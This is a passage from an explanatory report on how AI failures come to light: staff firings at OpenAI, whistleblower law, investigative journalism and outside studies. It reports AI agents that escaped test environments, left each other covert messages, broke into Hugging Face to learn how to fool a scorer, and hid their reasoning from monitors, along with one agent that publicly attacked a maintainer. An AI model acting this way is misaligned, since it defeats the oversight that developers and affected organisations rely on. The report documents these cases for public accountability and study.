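The members of Congress wrote to Altman on 29 October that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation.

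#### The researchers' account

The three replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs and give a separate explanation for each person.

Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still working out its policies. Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

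Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. He says he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

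Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which had nothing to do with outside evaluators. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also deny being the source of a leak to *The Information*, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model harder to monitor. The three say they do not know who leaked this and that the article undermined their own work. According to Constantin, they say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

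#### Which account is right?

The public evidence establishes neither retaliation nor misconduct. Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni had close contact with outsiders, but they disagree about whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing them during the investigation. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the policies with their dates, without revealing any secrets about its models.

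The disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. Many people who care about privacy use them routinely, but they also erase the record that could have shown whether the researchers kept to the rules. A safety researcher discussing sensitive work should have foreseen this.

Even if the three did break the rules, their dismissal could still have been retaliation. A company that searches an employee's phone and email will often find some violation, so it matters whether OpenAI dismissed other people who had done the same things. The members of Congress asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

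Wang's explanation is the hardest to reconcile with a dismissal. If she did report an accidental click within minutes, and had already asked the company to remove her access, firing her for it looks unreasonable. But only her side has described the incident in detail.

The researchers worry most about their former colleagues, who they say are now afraid to speak. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the public currently hears about safety incidents only when the laboratories choose to reveal them. OpenAI did not choose to reveal its staff's debate about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example. But the dismissals do give employees a reason to avoid outside evaluators, whose published findings are usually better evidence than a leak.

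### The Axios report on unreleased models

Some staff kept talking despite the dismissals. On 24 November 2026, less than eight weeks after they were reported, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their strongest internal models.

Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the newest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

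#### How to check a leak

A reporter who promises anonymity usually knows who the source is. The reporter can confirm the person's job, ask how they know what they claim, look for someone else who knows it independently, and put the claims to the company, but readers see only the published story.

Documents make an insider's claims much easier to check. In 2023 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* published findings from about 100 gigabytes of internal Tesla files, including thousands of customers' complaints about cars that accelerated or braked unexpectedly. A Fraunhofer research institute examined the files at the paper's request and found no sign of forgery. Reporters also contacted customers whose complaints appeared in the files. Tesla demanded that the paper delete the data and blamed a former employee for stealing it, which largely confirmed that the files were real. Readers could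 therefore be confident that customers had complained and that Tesla knew, though none of this proved that Tesla's software had caused the problems.

The source, Lukasz Krupski, a former service technician in Norway, later identified himself. He had lost his job, and Tesla took him to court.

Mills's article does not quote or reproduce internal documents, but outsiders can check parts of it against public facts. Both companies clearly have stronger models than they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

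Named people have expressed similar fears. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development. They also state under their own names that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, making the same point.

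Readers cannot check the article's alarming claim about containment, because the article does not identify the models that resisted control, describe the tests, or give their dates. "Difficult to contain" could describe a model that broke out of a secure network, or one that kept ignoring an instruction to stay in a certain folder.

It is also unclear how many employees "many" means. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but some worked outside the two companies, which together employ thousands. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, and several sources may have heard about the same test from the same colleague. The article's headline, which called the models "too powerful to ever release", was also stronger than the text, since some sources expected a solution.

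The article is therefore good evidence that staff at both companies were seriously debating whether to release their best models, but weak evidence about how dangerous any particular model is.

In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies did not dispute the report's main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the training of a recent model so that it could improve security. These replies make the report more credible, but they do not confirm what happened in the tests.

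### Dangerous but legal

The sources in the Axios story would have had trouble finding a US law that clearly protected them. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law, but much of what worries AI staff is legal.

OpenAI says it had no legal duty to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If that is right, an employee who had gone to the authorities in June 2025 would have been reporting a lawful decision, and most whistleblower laws would not have covered the report.

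The US has no general federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that one federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Federal law generally protects private-company employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body about the risk.

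#### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main US state law written for this situation. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models, but protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

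The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law's AI safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, where eight victims died, would not have reached that threshold.

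SB 53 would also have done little for most of the insiders described here. Coxon trained models and did not manage their risks, so he probably would not have qualified for protection. Korbak probably would have, but METR is neither an authority nor part of OpenAI. The law does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

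"Illusion" is too harsh, though, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its models during tests and then doesn't, a safety employee can report that as a violation without having to show that 50 people might die.

#### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

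In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, covering contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so an amendment to it has a much better chance than a standalone bill. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Congress had passed none of these when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

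The proposed standard is much wider than California's. Courts have applied the same words to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. But the word "specific" still excludes many reports, because courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. An engineer who reports that a particular model escaped from a particular test would have a strong claim to protection, while someone who reports that AI in general may one day escape human control would have a weak one.

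#### New York

New York is an exception among the states because its labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use it confidentially or anonymously.

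The portal provides a way to report but creates no new legal right. Its value depends on what James can do with a tip. She can already enforce state rules on data security and has wider powers over fraud, hacking and privacy violations. From January 2027 she will also be able to sue large AI developers under the state's RAISE Act, which requires them to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

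#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true, and they can go straight to an authority without reporting internally first.

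The directive can protect whistleblowers who go to the press, which the Californian law does not. To qualify, they must normally have already reported the problem and received no adequate response in time. This is not required when the public is in imminent danger, or when reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

If an employer punishes someone who has made a protected report, the employer has to prove that it had a different reason. This rule addresses the problem in the OpenAI dismissals, where outsiders could not tell which reason was decisive. An employer could not win by citing a breach of trust and refusing to give details.

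European law also protects whistleblowers who report lawbreaking, but the AI Act makes more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society, so an employee who reports a company for ignoring such a risk may be reporting a breach. The biggest weakness is that most people who build these models work in the US. An engineer whom OpenAI dismisses in San Francisco probably can't use a European directive to get the job back.

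### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test could help somebody attack another company. Conversations with chatbots contain users' private thoughts. Even the "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets.

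A leak can also set back safety work. Korbak and colleagues say the article about Astra undermined their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. Competitors will not join such talks if they expect to read about them in the press.

The argument from trust is also reasonable. Companies let outside evaluators see private records on the understanding that the evaluators will handle them carefully. Employees may stop writing frank warnings if they think a colleague will pass them to a reporter, which would leave less evidence for a court or regulator to find.

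But these arguments are reasons for keeping particular details secret, not for hiding the danger itself. An employee can tell a regulator that a model escaped from its test environment without publishing the method, and the regulator can be legally bound to keep the details secret. A lifelong ban on criticism is harder still to defend, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects the company's secrets. The ban only further prevents people from sharing opinions and facts that are already public.

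## What have journalists and outside researchers found?

Insiders usually leak to reporters, but reporters and researchers can also find failures without inside help. They compare a system's predictions with what later happened, demand records from governments that use it, or search what its users have posted online. How much they can prove depends mostly on the material they can get.

### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

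On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, told Hendrix in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that Meta wrote it for its own staff and the contract workers who moderated and trained its models. They used it to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable.

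*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a Reuters article published in Dawn, reports that Meta's rules let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. In one example of an acceptable answer, the chatbot called a shirtless child of eight "a masterpiece". The rules did not allow chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let Meta's assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

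Reuters sent Meta questions before publishing. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and had never matched company policy, though he admitted that Meta had enforced that policy inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and declined to share the new version.

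Stone's explanation is hard to accept because, according to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. But the rules are evidence of what Meta permitted, not of how often its chatbots behaved that way. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. Reuters then reported that Meta had approved similar behavior in writing.

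The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it. In a statement published with the letter, Hawley's office (2025) complained that Meta had withdrawn the passage only after it "got CAUGHT".

### How ProPublica tested a risk score

Almost a decade earlier, ProPublica, a non-profit US newsroom, had shown that outsiders can test an algorithm without a leak or access to its code. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, calls ProPublica's 2016 article "Machine Bias" the flagship investigation of racial bias in algorithms.

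ProPublica's article examined COMPAS, a score that some US courts used to judge how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who had faced new charges within two years. In the table, "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| ProPublica's data | Black defendants | White defendants |
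|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, countered that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people who received one went on to reoffend.

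Both calculations were correct. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk score, while Northpointe calculated how many of the people with a higher-risk score reoffended.

An invented example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, it flags 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In group B, it flags 180 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or 17%.

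The general formula, where *p* is the share of a group that reoffends and "precision" is the share of flagged people who do, is:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of reoffenders caught

If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot have the same precision, the same false positive rate and the same share of reoffenders correctly flagged in both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others proved this soon after the dispute began. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that was equally precise for both groups had to differ between them in its false positive rate, the share of reoffenders it flagged, or both.

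The mathematics does not settle which standard is fairer. A judge may want a high score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the risk of a false alarm. Both sides also counted new charges as reoffending, so both calculations are distorted if the police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct. ProPublica was right that false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, but it treated one definition of fairness as the only one.

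In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to about 45%. This did not affect the false positive rates that made the article famous, but it made the 63% and 59% in the table too high.

### Requests for government records

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a government for its records. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, has used them in nine countries to examine algorithms used to detect welfare fraud. Its experiences in Rotterdam and Sweden were almost opposite.

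#### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Braun and colleagues obtained the source code, the list of 315 facts the model used about each person and, after a year, the model itself.

Rotterdam refused to release the data it had used to train the model, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising it. The reporters then found the data, without names, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The city said this "should not have happened".

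The reporters had a working copy of the model, so they could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. For example, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The city's evaluation had found the model only 50% better at predicting fraud than choosing people at random.

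But the reporters did not know which people in the data had committed fraud, so they could show that the model gave higher scores to people with poor Dutch, but not that it was wrong about them more often. Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias. It had already stopped using the model in 2021, after its own tests showed bias that the city could not remove.

#### Sweden

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* first asked Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about its fraud algorithms in October 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refusals and two trips to court. The agency said releasing details would help fraudsters. As an experiment, the reporters asked for information that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it refused that request too.

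In 2018, the agency's supervisor, ISF, concluded that one of the models did not treat people equally. The reporters requested the data behind that conclusion, and ISF released it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them. The agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random, which let the reporters estimate how often different groups of people made mistakes in their applications.

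Among people who had made no mistakes, women were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as people with a Swedish background. But the model's flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background, so by Northpointe's standard the model was unfair to people with a Swedish background.

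The finding about women is firmer. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the model was slightly less precise when it flagged women.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that being selected does not disadvantage anyone because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This argument is weak because the agency could delay payments during an investigation. Lighthouse Reports never got the model's code or its list of inputs, so it could measure the errors but not explain them.

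#### The United States

US agencies often withhold more than Rotterdam did, because private companies build their algorithms. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked agencies about Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. Many never replied. Some released contracts that required the vendor to test the system, but when the group asked for the test results, agencies called them proprietary or confidential.

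### The break-in OpenAI kept quiet

Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to private companies, which can keep an incident quiet even when all their staff know about it. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

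Executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, but OpenAI's response largely confirmed the story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, had mentioned the break-in on a podcast. A company spokeswoman disputed his description but said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined.

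This was an ordinary security breach, not a malfunction of an AI system, and no one has reported that it hurt anyone. OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet were defensible. But hundreds of people knew about the break-in for more than a year before the public did, and for most of that time OpenAI was still asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

### Searching users' posts for scheming

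Users see failures too, and some post about them online. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

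| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model removed most irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after the researchers merged duplicates | 698 |

The highest-scoring incident began when a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software package, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this.

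Most of the 698 incidents were much weaker. The researchers counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes an agent openly disobeying its user. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest score that qualified. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with nine language models' ratings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' joint rating slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers had picked the 52 posts, and they used the same posts to choose the model. The test therefore does not show how many of the 698 incidents were real. Experts could have estimated that by rating a random sample of them.

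A user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, advertisements and anything that could easily be an ordinary error, but they accept that some false reports probably remain. The most harmful incidents are some of the least convincing examples of scheming. In one, a user asked a Google coding tool to clear a cache and it deleted everything on the drive, which looks more like a mistake than a deliberate act.

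The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. Models may have been scheming more, but companies also released several popular agents during those months. The researchers acknowledge that the rise could come from people using agents more or from changes in what people report.

The study provides evidence that these behaviours occur outside laboratories, but weaker evidence of how common they are. It also found many cases that were not in the AI Incident Database. Posts like these can lead companies to change their products. In July 2025, Replit apologised and changed its coding agent after a user complained on X that the agent had deleted a company's live database.

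### How the routes feed one another

Journalists often depend on courts and regulators for evidence. *Law as Source* (Shapira, 2018) uses the *Boston Globe*'s investigation of child abuse by Catholic priests as its main example. The reporters found the pattern by counting lawsuits against individual priests, and found the cover-up in church documents from court files. The courts had the evidence for years before the newspaper put it together and made people notice.

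Shapira examined the 25 projects that won the Pulitzer Prize for Investigative Reporting between 1995 and 2015. Legal sources played some part in 23 of them. In 13, their role was strong, meaning that the story would have been significantly different without them or might not have appeared at all.

Lawsuits or regulators' investigations were crucial in nine of the 25 projects, or 36%. Shapira's count of 13 is higher because its "legal sources" include freedom-of-information requests, which were the main legal source in four projects. Another seven relied mainly on lawsuits or regulators' investigations, and two relied on both these and freedom-of-information requests.

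Judging a source's importance is subjective, but Shapira had a second person rate the Pulitzer projects and asked the winners for their views. Most gave legal sources at least as much weight as he had. Prize-winning projects are not typical journalism, though, and his study measures which sources reporters used, not who first revealed a problem.

Legal sources mattered most in stories about companies. Of the six projects that investigated private businesses, five relied heavily on lawsuits or regulators, probably because reporters cannot use freedom-of-information laws to get a company's own files. Reporters therefore have less evidence when the victims cannot sue.

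Journalists have often reported on AI failures before anyone sued, as they did with UnitedHealth's algorithm and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Most lawsuits over AI are still at an early stage, so reporters may rely more on court files as discovery produces more documents.

In Sweden, a supervisory body criticised the welfare agency's model in 2018, but the agency rejected its conclusions. Reporters used the supervisory body's data to publish their own analysis in November 2024. The country's data protection authority (IMY) then opened an inquiry, and its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency has since stopped using the model.

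### Where reporting goes wrong

For another Reuters investigation, Horwitz placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that asked whether people wanted implausibly large returns. Meta's AI tool offered ten new versions, one of them promising "a steady weekly income with our proven system", according to the story reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. This is good evidence that the tool can make a scam more persuasive, but a single test cannot show how often it does so.

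The wording of a test also matters. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that laboratory experiments on scheming are often criticised for using prompts that push a model towards bad behaviour or invite it to play an evil AI. Such prompts can show what a model is capable of, but not what it tends to do in normal use. The same is true when a journalist coaxes a chatbot into saying something shocking, so readers need to know the exact prompt and how many attempts it took.

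Companies can also prepare for outside tests. Documents seen by Reuters describe how Meta realised that Japanese regulators were looking for scams in its public library of advertisements. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often used to find scams there. They then ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up, to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. That is true, but the deletions also made the search results a poor guide to the advertisements that remained. An AI developer could do the same by fixing a chatbot's answers to a well-known list of test questions.

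Leaked documents may be just as unrepresentative, because the leaker chooses them. Stone said the documents about scam advertising gave "a selective view". Stories that rely only on anonymous sources, like the Axios report on unreleased models, are even harder to check.

People tend to exaggerate even careful findings when they repeat them. Rotterdam scored about 30,000 people with its algorithm and investigated roughly 1,000 a year, not all of whom lost benefits, but Feathers writes that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands. Lighthouse Reports makes a smaller error in its own summary of the Swedish investigation. It says the algorithm had flagged everyone in the data, although the agency had chosen 1,047 of them at random.

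A newspaper can correct its own article, but not the reprints, summaries and database entries based on it. Outsiders can find mistakes more easily when reporters publish their data, as ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports did, though Barenstein's correction still took three years to appear. They cannot check a story based on a secret document this way. If Reuters had misread Meta's rules, Meta could have shown this by publishing them.

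## Who revealed the 2026 cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into or misused other people's computer systems. In most cases, the agents were being trained or tested. The cases are similar and happened within a few months of each other, so they are useful for studying how such failures become public.

### Warning signs inside OpenAI

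The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of what outsiders know about the warning signs comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in a software-storage service on OpenAI's internal network, a use nobody had intended. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

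On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and saw that agents were using the storage service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and on 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found, told the software's maker and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got out again on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

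OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack. The company admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that responders identified the message board on 27 June, but that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about it or see its significance. The public first learned of the May events on 5 August, when OpenAI described them at a security conference.

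### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and published the first account of it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and that the company had told the police. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, and suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one. The main model involved turned out to be an experimental OpenAI model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

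On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network started an investigation that its staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and digital keys) among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Willison reconstructed the events from OpenAI's conference talk.

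OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, only a day after making the connection. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that a notice five days earlier had named no culprit. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI anyway, because its own investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's storage service.

OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did find it on OpenAI's own network, but only six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Hugging Face deserves the credit for noticing the attack and also supplied the information that let OpenAI identify its own agents.

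### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. The researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

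They also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that its models broke in to get the solutions to their test. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, the researchers concluded that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. Outsiders could not have worked this out without OpenAI's private records.

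OpenAI set narrow limits on the investigation, excluding the events of May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. It could also redact anything not public. The researchers say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then extended this to six, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out.

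*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who thought this was far too little. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said groups like METR have to maintain good relations with a company to keep their access.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede Krueger's point. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement as they drafted and edited it, though they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they did not set out to assess how OpenAI's staff had responded to the warnings. OpenAI has since dismissed the researcher who was its technical contact for METR.

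### An earlier attempt on Hugging Face

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weak points.

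OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of 13 May in its August report. The report says an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face key that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing went further. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented that attack if it had caught the probing in May. This is plausible, but OpenAI's staff saw several later warnings and still let the tests continue.

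### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

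OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying such behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general.

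By then, much about the attack was already public. The complaint's most important new claim was that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

An allegation about what a company told investigators is stronger than most claims in a complaint, because the company can easily contradict it if it is false. Pusateri does not mention the number in the reply Boone quotes. But "lost control" could cover anything from a break-in to a harmless visit to a forbidden website. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell how serious the 50 or more undisclosed incidents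 were.

The state learned this number during an investigation in which it could issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, but only by letter. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

### Eight other cases

After OpenAI's admission in July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. A week later, Meta said one of its models had hacked a company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had run Meta's test and said the cause was a problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Google disclosed this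 only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

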